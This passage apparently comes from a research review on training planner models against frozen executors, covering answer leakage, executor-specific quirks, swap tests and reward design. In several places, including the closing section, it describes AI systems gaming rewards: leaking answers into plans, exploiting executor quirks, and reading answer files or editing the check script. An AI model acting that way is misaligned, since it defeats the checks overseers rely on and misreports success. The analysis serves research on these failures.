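| Harmful, well reasoned | 40% | 0.9 | 0.11 |

Good reasoning raises the reward only if the plan helps the executor. If the plan does harm, a high quality score lowers the reward further.

Han and colleagues compared training on this reward with training on success alone for three models. The executor always belonged to the same model family as the planner. Each figure is a percentage averaged over four sets of test problems.

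| Model | Code: untrained | Code: success only | Code: TraceLift | Maths: untrained | Maths: success only | Maths: TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.49 | 52.28 | 54.89 | 46.51 | 64.72 | 69.23 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 25.81 | 32.49 | 34.45 | 12.74 | 22.13 | 23.82 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.74 | 65.88 | 68.32 | 71.20 | 71.50 | 72.34 |

TraceLift did better than success-only training on all 24 combinations of model and test set. But success-only training also did better than no training on 22 of the 24, and in maths with Qwen2.5-7B it improved the score by 18 points, compared with TraceLift's 23. Misplaced credit may have limited what the planner learned, but the planner still improved.

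On code, the choice of reward also mattered less than how much of the planner was trained. The runs in the table used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. When Han and colleagues trained all of Qwen2.5-7B's weights, success-only training reached 57.90%, higher than TraceLift with LoRA, and TraceLift reached 60.26%. In maths, TraceLift did slightly better with LoRA than with full training.

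### Why subtracting the baseline changes nothing

Han and colleagues prove that rewarding uplift instead of success has no effect under GRPO, so it does not correct for a capable executor. Uplift subtracts the executor's success rate without a plan, which is the same for every plan in a group because all the plans are for the same problem. If each reward is rᵢ = c + sᵢ, where c is the same for all plans, the group mean also contains c, so c cancels when the mean is subtracted from rᵢ. The standard deviation does not depend on c either, so every advantage stays the same.

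For example, suppose the executor succeeds 85% of the time with no plan, and 95%, 90%, 85% and 80% of the time with four different plans. The uplifts are 10, 5, 0 and −5 percentage points. The advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether the reward is success or uplift.

This weakens Si and colleagues' objection to the plain success reward, because training reinforces a poor plan with a high reward only if the other plans for the same problem get lower rewards.

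A capable executor still makes the signal noisier. Suppose it succeeds 85% of the time regardless of the plan, and tries each of four plans once. In 48% of these groups of four, some attempts will pass and others fail. If exactly one fails, that plan gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, although all four are equally useless. Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove this noise. Running more trials per plan would help, as would leaving out problems that the executor can already solve.

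Uplift matters when a developer compares plans for different problems or uses an algorithm that doesn't subtract a group mean. It also matters in TraceLift's reward, which multiplies uplift by a quality score that differs between plans. If the reward multiplied quality by success instead, well-written plans that did nothing would earn extra reward whenever the executor could solve the problem alone.

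### Which parts of the reward matter

Han and colleagues tested the parts of the reward on code problems with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Reward | Formula | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 50.49% |
| Success only | X | 52.28% |
| Success and quality, without uplift | 0.5X + 0.5m | 51.55% |
| Quality times uplift, without success | mU | 52.69% |
| Ordinary language model as judge, score j | 0.5X + 0.5jU | 51.54% |
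| Full TraceLift | 0.5X + 0.5mU | 54.89% |

Adding the quality score m to the success reward, without multiplying it by uplift, gave a slightly worse result than rewarding success alone. With that reward, a plan that lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points still scores higher overall if its quality score is more than 0.2 higher. Multiplying quality by uplift prevents this, but without the separate success term, a useful plan with a low quality score earns little reward, and one with a score of 0 earns none.

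Replacing the trained scorer with an ordinary judge shows where the gain came from. Han and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same marking criteria, and it gave the top mark to 573 of 600 plans. When the score j is the same for every plan in a group, the reward ranks the plans by success alone, so this version was nearly equivalent to success-only training. It scored 0.7 points lower than success-only training, which gives a rough idea of how much such results vary by chance.

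TraceLift's gain seems to depend on its trained scorer's ability to tell plans apart. TraceLift also runs the executor more often on each plan than success-only training does, which might have helped by making its reward less noisy. But the version with the ordinary judge had the same reward structure, including the uplift trials, and did no better than success-only training. Relying on a trained scorer brings back some of the risk of optimising against it, but multiplying the quality score by uplift limits that risk. In the main run, uplift averaged about 0.03 over the first 100 steps and 0.08 at the end. At an uplift of 0.08, an error of 0.5 in a plan's quality score changes the expected reward by only 0.02.

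The number of trials used to estimate uplift had no clear effect. The average score was 53.75% with one trial, 54.89% with three and 53.18% with five. Han and colleagues suggest that with five trials, small positive and negative effects cancel out and leave too little contrast between plans. That is hard to reconcile with their proof that the estimate is correct on average for any number of trials K, with a variance of at most 1/(2K). More trials should make real differences easier to see. The gap between three and five trials is 21 tasks out of 1,228, which could easily be chance. Extra trials also remove only some of the noise, because half of the reward still depends on the single attempt X.

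One example from Han and colleagues shows what success-only training can miss. The task is to count the vowels in a word, with "y" counting only at the end. The untrained planner tended to leave out the rule about "y". After success-only training, the plan could list "y" among the ordinary vowels and also add one for a final "y", so a program that followed it would count three vowels in "day" instead of two. After TraceLift training, the plan listed the five ordinary vowels and treated a final "y" separately. TraceLift plans were also shorter, averaging 136 tokens in the last 150 steps, compared with 166 for success-only plans. Han and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't establish how common such errors are.

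### When the plan contains the answer

Han and colleagues also asked their trained planners to solve the maths problems alone. With Qwen2.5-7B, the planner trained on success scored 65.62% without the executor and 64.72% with it. The TraceLift planner scored 70.19% without the executor and 69.23% with it. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that training hadn't produced reasoning that only the executor could use. But the scores also suggest that the planner was doing most of the problem-solving. A detailed maths plan can easily give away the answer, and two of the plans they present as good examples calculate it. One divides 60 by 6 to get 10, and the other adds 9,801, 99 and 1 to get 9,901.

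Neither success nor uplift penalises leakage, since a correct answer in the plan raises both. Leakage does harm when the executor is better at the task than the planner. Suppose a planner's own answers are right 70% of the time, and every executor copies any answer it is given. A small executor that solves 45% of problems alone would rise to 70%, while a large one that solves 80% alone would fall to 70%. A planner trained with the small executor would learn to leak, and the harm would appear only when someone used it with the large one.

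In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) faced the problem of leaked answers with ReQueR, a system that rewrites questions to make them easier for a language model to answer. A rewritten question might define variables for a word problem or remove irrelevant details. The rewriter is a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, and the executors are frozen models called solvers. The solvers used in training have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so the rewriter is often more capable than the solver and can earn reward by putting the answer in the rewritten question.

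To discourage the rewriter from leaking answers, Zhou and colleagues measure how much more predictable the rewritten question makes the correct answer. A separate model calculates the answer's perplexity, which for a one-token answer is 1 divided by the probability that the model gives it. If the perplexity after the original question is more than five times the perplexity after the rewritten one, the rewriter loses 1 point, which cancels the point it earns for a success.

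In one example, the correct answer is 7, which has a perplexity of 35.81 after the original question. If the rewritten question adds that the answer is "seven", the perplexity falls to 1.10, a ratio of 32.6. If it says the answer equals 2³ − 1, the ratio is 17.5. Both rewrites count as leaks, but a search for the digit 7 would miss them.

The test can miss a leaked answer when the answer is easy to guess. Perplexity can't be lower than 1, so if it starts at 5 or less, the ratio can't exceed 5. A model that can't distinguish between four options gives each a probability of about 25%, which is a perplexity of 4. A rewritten multiple-choice question could therefore name the correct option without any penalty. Zhou and colleagues trained on maths problems with open answers, where this matters less.

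Without the penalty, accuracy on validation problems rose quickly early in training and then declined. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as the rewriter learning to leak. The final results, in per cent, show a modest cost:

| Solver and test | No rewriter | Supervised training only | Full ReQueR | No leak penalty | No solver pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH-500 | 49.05 | 50.68 | 54.40 | 53.78 | 52.12 |
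| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM-Plus | 45.28 | 50.42 | 61.57 | 59.42 | 54.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 46.12 | 48.56 | 54.00 | 53.28 | 48.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Plus | 67.24 | 68.46 | 71.76 | 70.05 | 68.32 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 76.68 | 78.72 | 83.00 | 81.15 | 78.40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM-Plus | 81.75 | 82.81 | 85.43 | 83.82 | 82.95 |

Removing the penalty lowered scores by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points, and every score stayed well above the score with no rewriter. These results don't show the "catastrophic failure" that Zhou and colleagues warn leaking leads to with new solvers. Even the 72-billion-parameter solver, which had the least to gain from a small model's answers, lost less than 2 points. The training was short, at six passes through 2,048 problems, and the late decline suggests that the loss might grow with longer training. Average accuracy varied little with the exact threshold, staying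 between 66.7% and 67.6% for thresholds from 2 to 7.

### The solver pool

The pool of solvers mattered more than the leak penalty. During training, each problem is assigned to one solver, and the rewriter writes eight versions of the question. If the solver fails on all eight, the problem moves to a stronger solver for the next pass, and if it succeeds on all eight, the problem moves to a weaker one. Without the pool, scores fell by 2.3 to 6.7 points, and for the two larger solvers, reinforcement learning added almost nothing to the earlier supervised training.

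This comparison can't show whether the rewriter had become too specialised, because removing the pool takes away two benefits at once. The pool exposes the rewriter to several solvers, which discourages rewrites that suit only one of them. It also increases the share of groups that contain both successes and failures, which GRPO needs in order to learn.

Zhou and colleagues do not say what replaced the pool. The most likely replacement is the 1.7-billion-parameter solver alone. In a separate experiment, a rewriter trained only with that solver scored 78.40% on MATH-500 when paired with the 72-billion-parameter solver. This is exactly the figure in the table, though one matching number does not prove that the setups were the same.

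That separate experiment measures specialisation better. Across three larger solvers and three maths tests, accuracy averaged 67.1% without a rewriter, between 69.7% and 70.0% with a rewriter trained on a single solver, and 70.8% with one trained on the whole pool. Even the rewriter trained only with the smallest solver raised the largest solver's average by 3.9 points. Training on a single solver therefore gave most of the benefit, and training on the pool added about 1 point.

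Other changes to the training had even smaller effects. Replacing the smallest solver with a Llama model raised average accuracy from 64.0% to 64.3%. In another set of tests, leaving out the supervised stage lowered the average from 68.0% to 67.7%, still above the 65.0% without a rewriter.

### Screening hints for leaks

Leakage is easiest when the planner can see the correct answer. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a hint writer that receives the problem, the solver's failed attempt and a reference solution. Unlike a fixed executor, the solver trains alongside the hint writer. It has to work without hints afterwards, so it learns little from a hint that gives too much away.

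Their method, HiLL, gives a fixed penalty of −0.2 to any hint that reveals the final answer or a key intermediate calculation. Other hints earn the product of two factors. One is the chance that eight attempts with the hint would include both successes and failures, calculated from the observed success rate. If all eight attempts succeed, the hint earns nothing. The other factor falls as the solver's correct solutions depend more on the hint. For a solution τ, Xia and colleagues define this reliance as

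ρ = log P(τ with the hint) − log P(τ without the hint)

If ρ̄ is the average reliance ρ over correct solutions, the success rate without the hint is at least exp(−ρ̄) times the rate with it. When half of the attempts with a hint succeed, the guaranteed success rate without it is about 25% for an average reliance of 0.7 but only 2.5% for an average of 3. In practice, Xia and colleagues divide ρ by the length of the solution, so the guarantee no longer applies directly. A 500-token solution with a reliance of only 0.01 per token has a total reliance of 5, and at an average of 5 the guaranteed rate is less than 1% of the rate with the hint.

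Without the reliance factor, the solver came to depend more on the hints as training went on, and the hints were longer and did more of the algebra. Including the factor raised average accuracy on maths tests from 23.7% to 24.6% for a small Llama model and from 42.7% to 44.2% for a Qwen model. Training with no hints gave 21.9% and 41.1%, so even the less carefully screened hints, those produced without the factor, were better than none, as with ReQueR.

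The screen is not perfect. In one problem, the task is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezium, which is exactly 25. A hint that Xia and colleagues present as conceptual guidance includes the phrase "a result just above 25". This leaves little doubt about the answer, though it doesn't state it exactly.

Hou and colleagues screen their hints about photographs differently. When they build the training data, GPT-5 drafts each hint with the correct answer in view, and a second call to GPT-5 edits out anything that reveals it. The second call flagged 8.4% of first drafts for changes, and they discarded the 2.6% of hints that still broke the rules at the end. The small model that learns from these hints never receives the answer. A final GRPO stage compares each model's answers with and without the hint.

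They then checked 100 of the finished hints by hand and found no leaks. They also trained small text classifiers to pick the correct answer from the list of options, with or without the hint. Adding the hint never improved the guesses significantly. The classifiers weren't given the photographs, so they would miss a hint that reveals the answer only to someone looking at the picture. The manual check covers that case for only 100 hints.

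Labiad and colleagues found little leakage even without a penalty for it. They told their planner not to solve the problems, and an automatic check found the correct answer in only 0.44% of its hints. Leaking answers would probably have raised the planner's reward. When they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to answer directly, it solved 16.3% of the test problems on the first attempt, whereas the larger executor solved only 2.2% with the trained planner's hints.

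## Plans that work only for the executor they were trained on

Unlike a leaked answer, which helps any executor that copies it, an executor-specific plan scores well because of something that only the training executor does. Its benefit therefore disappears when another executor runs it.

Fitting a plan to its executor is often sensible. Suppose the executor in the meeting-room problem tends to overlook that one meeting can start at the minute another ends. A plan with an instruction to release rooms before adding new ones corrects this weakness and does no harm to an executor that never makes the mistake. Now suppose that, by some accident of its training data, the same executor writes a correct program whenever a plan contains the phrase "room sweep, style 4". A planner that happens to produce the phrase will learn to use it. The phrase would mean nothing to another executor or to a colleague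 reading the plan, and it might stop working when the provider updates the model.

The reminder, a harmless adaptation, can earn the same reward as the phrase, which is a harmful dependence on a quirk. To tell them apart, a developer has to replace the executor with a different one or a person and measure the uplift again. A fall in uplift is weak evidence of harmful dependence by itself, because a stronger executor leaves fewer failures for any plan to correct. It is more informative to compare the original planner with a second one trained on the new executor from the start. If the second planner adds 10 percentage points to the success rate and the original adds 8, four-fifths of the available benefit carried over.

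### A question-rewriting agent

Researchers at Google encountered strange language fitted to an executor while working with much smaller models than today's. In *Ask the Right Questions*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to rewrite clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* before passing them to BiDAF, a question-answering model that picks an answer out of web search snippets. The rewriter started as an ordinary paraphrasing model. They kept BiDAF frozen and rewarded the rewriter using F1, a measure of word overlap between BiDAF's answer and the correct one.

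On the test set, BiDAF's F1 was 34.6 with the original clues, 31.0 with the untrained paraphraser's best rewrite and 36.8 with the trained agent's. The full system asked 20 versions of each question, used another network to choose among the answers, and scored 45.6. Doing the same with the untrained paraphraser gave 42.9, so most of the improvement over BiDAF alone came from asking many versions and selecting among the answers.

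The trained agent's questions read oddly. One clue says that Gandhi was deeply influenced by the count who wrote *War and Peace*. The untrained model turned this into "Who influenced count wrote war?", which is clumsy but recognisably a question. After training, the agent asked "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" In a follow-up analysis, *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2018) found that 99.8% of the agent's questions began with "What is name", an opening that never occurs in the original clues. They suspect this is because nearly all the answers are names of some kind. The agent also repeated words and sometimes invented them, as when it changed "dense" to "densey".

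Some of these habits make sense given how BiDAF works. It processes words partly as strings of letters, so "densey" still resembles "dense", and a repeated word has more chances to match a word in the snippets. After training, the rewriter's questions got better answers, but its score on a separate paraphrasing test fell from 11.4 to 8.6 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human paraphrases.

Odd wording is a reason to run a swap test, but it doesn't determine the result. Buck and colleagues point out that repeating informative words and trimming word endings are classic search-engine techniques, which could well help other systems that match keywords. "Densey" looks more like a quirk. If BiDAF is the only system that receives the questions, their odd wording doesn't harm the user.

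### Private meanings

A person can take the executor's place in a simpler task, the reference game. A speaker describes one of several pictures, and a listener has to pick it out from the description. The speaker corresponds to the planner, the listener to the executor, and a correct choice to task success.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained each speaker alongside a listener network on pairs of similar cartoon scenes. They then gave the speakers' descriptions to people choosing between two pictures, where chance accuracy is 50%.

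| Speaker | Success with its own listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no training on success | 77% | 78% |
| Trained on success alone, from scratch | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model fine-tuned on success, no KL penalty | 82% | 62% |
| Trained on captions and success together | 94% | 71% |
| Chooses among a frozen captioner's sentences, first version | 92% | 81% |
| Chooses among a frozen captioner's sentences, second version | 83% | 86% |

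The speaker that did best with its own listener was useless to human listeners. Two other speakers, trained on both language and task success, did worse with people than a captioning model that had never played the game.

Lazaridou and colleagues call it "language drift" when messages move away from human language, and they distinguish three forms. In structural drift, the grammar breaks down, as in "it is camping camping". In semantic drift, words change their meaning, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. Pragmatic drift is harder to notice, because the sentence is fluent and true but the listener infers more from it than a person would.

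To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues let a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was accurate and in good English. When training changed only the part of the speaker that chose the caption, success was 88% with the trained listener and 92% with people. When training also changed how both networks processed the pictures, success rose to 96% with the listener and fell to 88% with people. In one round, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The listener picked correctly, though a person could only guess. The two networks had apparently come to share an extra meaning for the caption, perhaps that the hat was yellow or the picture was darker.

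A frozen executor can't take part in such an agreement, so this result applies less directly to planners trained against one. Lazaridou and colleagues also trained speakers against a listener that had learned from human captions and then stayed fixed. The gap between success with the listener and success with people narrowed in most cases but didn't close. The speaker trained on captions and success together reached 80% with the fixed listener and 68% with people. Of the two speakers that chose among a captioner's sentences, one reached 93% with the listener and 86% with people, and the other reached 88% and 87%. Even when the listener is frozen, the speaker can still adjust to it.

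The caption-choosing speakers kept most of their success with people because they could only pick from 20 sentences written by a model with frozen weights. A planner that can write anything has more ways to find an executor's quirks, and a KL penalty restricts it only loosely.

### Listeners that are certain about nonsense

A speaker can exploit a frozen listener that responds confidently to messages it has no basis for understanding. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, demonstrated this with games that each used three pictures of coloured shapes, so chance accuracy was 33%. They trained listeners on ordinary descriptions such as "blue circle", froze them, and then trained speakers to be understood by one of these frozen listeners.

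One experiment varied the number of tokens, or word pieces, that a speaker could use. With only the 15 tokens that occur in the ordinary descriptions, a speaker succeeded in 90% of new games with its training listener and 80% with new listeners. With the 51,000 tokens of the language model GPT-2, a speaker succeeded in 94% of games with its training listener and 36% with new ones, and only 1% of the tokens used were related to the shapes and colours in the game.

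Testing on new games with the same listener would have missed the problem, since the speaker with the large vocabulary did slightly better there. A developer who tests a planner only on new tasks, and not with new executors, learns nothing about how much the planner depends on the executor it was trained with.

The cause was the listener's confidence. Let L(t | u) be the probability that the listener gives to the target picture t after the message u. The speaker learns to minimise

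−log L(t | u)

An ideal listener would give every picture the same probability when a message is meaningless. Wang and colleagues found that the uncertainty of a single-network listener was almost as low for gibberish as for normal descriptions. If the listener gives the target a probability of 0.99 after gibberish and 0.92 after a plain description, the speaker's loss is 0.01 for the gibberish and 0.08 for the description, so training favours gibberish.

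Their remedy was to average many listeners, each trained from a different random start on different data:

L(t | u) = (1/n) Σ Lʲ(t | u)

The listeners agree about normal descriptions, but each reacts to nonsense in its own arbitrary way. Suppose 30 listeners are each certain what a meaningless message refers to, with ten choosing each of three pictures. The average probability of the target is then 1/3 and the loss is 1.10, far worse than the 0.08 for a plain description. In the experiments, speakers trained with larger groups did better with new listeners, and the gap between their performance with training listeners and with new ones closed. A substitute that takes less compute, imitating a group by randomly switching off parts of a single listener, left the listener as overconfident as before and did not help.

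A planner rewarded for the executor's actual success, rather than its stated confidence, can still learn to write plans that make little sense. A language model given a half-meaningless plan usually writes a definite program instead of asking what the plan means, so the planner can learn which meaningless plans happen to produce correct programs. An executor that rejected unclear plans would prevent some of this.

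### Swap tests with language models

The experiments with listeners used small networks and toy pictures. Since 2026, several groups have trained systems around one frozen language model and then tested them with other models. The groups optimised different things, and transfer ranged from almost none to almost complete.

The least transfer occurred in a study of harnesses. A harness is everything that surrounds a model in an agent: its instructions, tools and rules for what happens when. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to improve the harness of another, the executor. For six rounds, the optimising model read records of the executor's failed attempts at repairing real software and edited the harness. The executor's weights stayed fixed, and the researchers used validation tasks to choose which round's harness to keep. A harness resembles a plan that the executor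 receives for every task, and the optimising model acts as the planner.

For the swap test, they took ten harnesses developed with one small commercial model and ran them unchanged with Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2. The average benefit across the ten was close to zero. Eight of the harnesses came from optimisers that did not revise their own methods as they ran. Compared with the starting harness, these eight raised the repair success rate by an average of 2.6 percentage points with the original executor but lowered it by an average of 1.8 points with DeepSeek. These effects are small, and individual scores have standard errors of up to about two points, so the results support the conclusion that the gains vanished, but not that the harnesses did damage.

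Two harnesses from this study scored almost the same with the executor they were trained on but very differently with Qwen. With the original executor, they scored 32.4% and 33.0%, compared with 28.7% for the starting harness. With Qwen, the first scored 21.0% and the second 12.7%, compared with 13.9% for the starting harness.

Wang and colleagues examined the test runs to see why the first harness had helped Qwen. Under the starting harness, Qwen made all its file edits through shell commands, and in eight tasks the quotation marks in the text broke the commands, so no repair reached the file. The first harness supplied an editing tool that avoided the shell. Qwen used it in all 108 tasks and solved those eight. The second harness mostly corrected habits of the small commercial model that Qwen did not share. On another set of tasks, where the executor never sent edits through the shell in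 that way, no harness produced a comparable improvement.

Changing the tasks did less damage than changing the executor. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues developed harnesses with one executor on Python repairs, then tested them with the same executor on newer repairs in Go, Java, Rust and TypeScript. The starting harness solved 25.3% of these, and the best two new harnesses solved 35.6% and 37.9%.

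### Guidance for one maths solver

In *Beyond Experience Retrieval*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a setup closer to the standard planner and executor. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model, SEAM, writes guidance for a maths problem: an analysis of what is difficult, advice, and a step-by-step reference plan. A frozen Qwen3-4B model then solves the problem. They trained SEAM with GRPO on 5,000 problems and rewarded it when the guidance had all its parts and the executor's answer was correct.

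On the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong school students, Qwen3-4B scored 38.0% alone and 46.0% with the trained guidance. It scored 37.4% with untrained guidance in the same format, so the gain came from the training, not the format.

Li and colleagues then used the same guidance model with three other executors. It improved scores by 27.9% for a distilled Llama model, 22.7% for GPT-4o and 25.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, over what each scored alone. A separate guidance model they had trained for the Llama model improved its score by 44.8%. They conclude that fitting guidance to one executor limits its use with others.

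In percentage points, the limit looks less severe. The Llama model scored 24.3% alone, about 31.1% with guidance fitted to Qwen and 35.2% with guidance fitted to Llama, so roughly three-fifths of the gain carried over. The relative improvement was also larger with all three new executors than with Qwen3-4B, where it was 21%. The 2025 AIME has only 30 problems, so the two kinds of guidance differ by little more than one problem. Li and colleagues built SEAM to be executor-specific and describe this as a deliberate trade-off, but most of what it learned also helped other models.

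### Workflows for several executors

*FlowSteer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete swap test, which crosses three training executors with six target executors. The planner is a small designer model that builds a workflow one edit at a time. It can add steps such as planning, splitting the problem up, writing a program, testing, reviewing, voting among several answers and formatting the result. The executor then carries out every step. The reward depends on the workflow's structure and the final answer, and a correct answer counts only if the structure is acceptable.

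Zhang and colleagues trained a separate designer with each of three executors, then froze the designers and measured average scores on twelve sets of questions, maths problems and programming tasks. The last column gives the average score across Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.5-9B, three executors that none of the designers trained with.

| Designer trained with | Score with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Score with Claude Opus 4.5 | Score with GPT-OSS-120B | Score with three new executors |
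|---|---|---|---|---|
| No designer | 72.9 | 78.4 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.8 | 89.9 | 80.0 | 79.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6 | 92.0 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.6 | 87.2 | 80.6 | 78.7 |

Each of the three training executors performs best with the designer that trained with it, by 0.5 to 4.8 points. Using a designer adds an average of 13.5 points when the training and target executors match and 11.3 when they differ, so about 84% of the benefit transfers to a different executor.

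Some of the benefit came from workflow tools such as testing and voting, but the part due to training the designer also carried over to a different executor. Zhang and colleagues compared trained and untrained designers using GPT-4o mini as the executor. On a set of competition maths problems, GPT-4o mini scored 60.9% alone, 71.8% with the untrained designer and 81.3% with a designer trained on GPT-OSS-120B. On a set of short Python exercises, the figures were 64.8%, 64.1% and 84.4%.

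A system that answers questions about images is a weaker test of whether a planner works with a new executor. In *MMDynOpt-Agent*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent to prompt a larger frozen model over several rounds, rewarding correct answers and fewer, shorter exchanges. They report that the agent keeps its performance when another model replaces the larger one. But the agent also reads the question and image itself and writes the final answer, so it could make up for the new model's misunderstandings or answer easier questions without its help. A planner whose role ends when it hands over the plan can't do either.

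### Why some gains carry over

Whether optimised text helps a new executor seems to depend mostly on its content. FlowSteer's designer chooses a structure, and checking a result before submitting it helps nearly every model. SEAM writes advice about the problem, which is equally hard whichever model solves it. The harness optimiser corrected one executor's recorded failures, and those corrections help another executor only if it fails in the same way. The editing tool's results fit this explanation, since it helped Qwen, which had the weakness, far more than it helped DeepSeek.

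The optimisers also had access to different information. GRPO gives a planner only a score for each plan. The harness optimiser could read everything the executor did, including its usual behaviour and characteristic mistakes, which makes it much easier to write instructions tailored to that executor. More detailed feedback may therefore produce more dependence on the executor, though no experiment here varied only the feedback.

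The methods also differ in the feedback they get after the swap. FlowSteer's designer gets a response to each edit as it builds a workflow, so it has some chance to repair one that the new executor handles badly. SEAM writes its guidance in one go, and the harnesses in the swap test were fixed in advance.

Some of the contrast may also reflect the size of the original gains, which was over 13 points for FlowSteer and under three for the harnesses. Choosing the best of several rounds on 50 validation tasks would overstate such small gains by chance, leaving little real improvement to transfer. The harness study is good evidence that small gains on one executor don't predict gains on another, but weaker evidence that optimisation made the harnesses depend on the original executor's quirks.

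None of these swap tests found a drop close to that of the 2021 speakers, whose success fell to chance with new listeners. One likely reason is that today's planners, unlike the speakers with the large vocabulary, start as capable language models and write for other capable language models that learned from much of the same text. Plain instructions already work well, so there is less to gain from a private code.

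### A reward with two executors

Si and colleagues trained EAGLET, the planner they published in October 2025, with a reward based on how much each plan helps two executors, a stronger and a weaker version of the same small Llama model. A plan that only the stronger version can follow gets a lower reward than one that helps both. The design also addresses their objection that a capable executor can succeed despite a poor plan, since the weaker version is less able to do so.

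The planner first learned from example plans and then went through reinforcement learning. In an ablation, the average score was 79.6 without reinforcement learning, 81.5 when the reward was a single executor's success rate, and 84.0 with the full two-executor reward. The single-executor reward therefore produced 1.9 points of the 4.4-point gain. If over-optimisation set in easily, this reward should have lowered the score, but the score still rose.

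The ablation doesn't show that the single-executor planner had become executor-specific. Besides using a second executor, the full version's reward measures the gain from a plan, while the single-executor reward measures plain success. Subtracting a fixed baseline would make no difference under GRPO, so the second executor is a likely source of the extra 2.5 points. But a second executor, like ReQueR's pool of solvers, also reduces the number of groups in which every plan scores the same and the planner learns nothing.

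GPT-5's improvement with the planner is better evidence that the planner generalises. GPT-5 is far more capable than either Llama model and comes from a different developer, yet the planner closed nearly a quarter of the gap between GPT-5's average score and a perfect one. A planner that relied mainly on patterns specific to a small Llama model should not have helped GPT-5. The result doesn't show that training with a second executor was necessary, since FlowSteer and SEAM also helped new executors after training with only one.

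### Training on a pool of executors

With a larger pool, the reward can be the average success rate over k executors, so a trick that works with only one of them adds little to the reward. For the invented plans A and B from earlier, adding one executor that responds as the others do gives A an average of 69% and B an average of 62.5%, so training favours A.

A plan can still have a good average success rate if it usually fails with one executor. A plan that succeeds 95% of the time with two executors and 20% with a third averages 70%, slightly more than plan A. Rewarding the lowest success rate in the pool would rule that plan out, but the signal would be noisier, because the lowest of several measured rates is often low partly by chance.

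Trying each plan with a pool of three executors instead of one triples the number of calls. A developer can instead keep the number of calls fixed and divide them among the executors, provided that all the plans in a GRPO group are tried with the same executors. Otherwise a mediocre plan can beat a good one because it was given to a stronger executor. ReQueR avoids this by sending each problem to only one solver at a time.

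FlowSteer's matched designers led the others by up to 4.8 points, so if the deployed executor is known in advance, training a planner on a pool of executors may lose part of that lead. The benefit of a pool can also be small, as it was for ReQueR, whose single-solver rewriters already transferred well.

Training with a single well-chosen executor may give some of the benefit of training with a pool. FlowSteer's designer trained with Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the three training executors, gave GPT-OSS-120B 97% of the gain it got from its own designer. The designer trained with GPT-OSS-120B gave Opus 65% of the gain Opus got from its own designer. The Opus-trained designer was also the best of the three with every new executor, though by small margins.

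Some developers will prefer to wait until the executor changes and then adapt. The harness study tested this with two more rounds of optimisation on the new executor. One harness's score rose from 24.7% to 33.3% with DeepSeek after one round, while another's fell from 26.9% to 22.8% after two. The best of ten adapted harnesses beat the best of two developed from scratch in the same number of rounds, but having more candidates favours the adapted group.

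Averaging success over a pool of executors doesn't expose quirks that the whole pool shares. Suppose a phrase triggers a correct program in every model of one family, with 90% success, while other models don't recognise it and succeed 35% of the time. Plans using the phrase will average 90% on a pool drawn from that family, whether it has two members or twenty. The pool needs executors that respond differently to such phrases, and adding members doesn't ensure this. EAGLET's two executors were versions of one model, so they may share quirks, much as the robot planner's ensembles of scorers shared errors. Even a varied pool is still a proxy for the executors outside it, and the theorems about exploitability apply to it as well.

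The listener experiments may show such shared quirks. With a pool of 30 listeners, speakers did well with new listeners, yet only 48% of the tokens they used came from the vocabulary of shapes and colours. Listeners may have ignored the rest as filler. But the new listeners had the same design and kind of training data as the pool, so they might also have shared its reactions to meaningless tokens. Wang and colleagues did not have people play the game. Testing a planner with an executor from another developer, used only for testing, would be harder than testing it with another member of the same family. Testing it with a person would be harder still, because people share few of a language model's accidental associations.

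## Passing the success check without doing the task

Training on a varied pool of executors makes a planner less dependent on any one of them, but every executor in the pool is scored by the same success check. If the check passes a result that doesn't meet the goal, a plan that leads to that result can score well with all of them, because they do what the plan says. Running the plan more often only confirms its high pass rate, and comparing it with no plan shows a large uplift. A swap test may find nothing wrong either, because a new executor can pass in the same way.

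The check for the meeting-room problem could go wrong in three ways. First, the tests may be incomplete. If no test list has more than twenty meetings, the planner can recommend a method that fails on longer lists. The check then needs better tests. Second, the executor may be able to find the answers. A file with the ten expected room counts might sit in its working folder, and the plan's first step might be to look there. The answers then have to move out of the executor's reach. Third, the executor might be able to alter the check, if it has permission to edit the script that compares its answers with the expected ones. That script has to run somewhere the executor can't write.

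Even a well-protected check is narrower than the goal. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as compression, because a check reduces everything people want from a result to a single score. A valid proof and an invented argument can therefore receive the same score. They class tampering with tests, tools or logs separately, because the model then changes the evaluation instead of exploiting a gap in it.

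### How often agents take shortcuts

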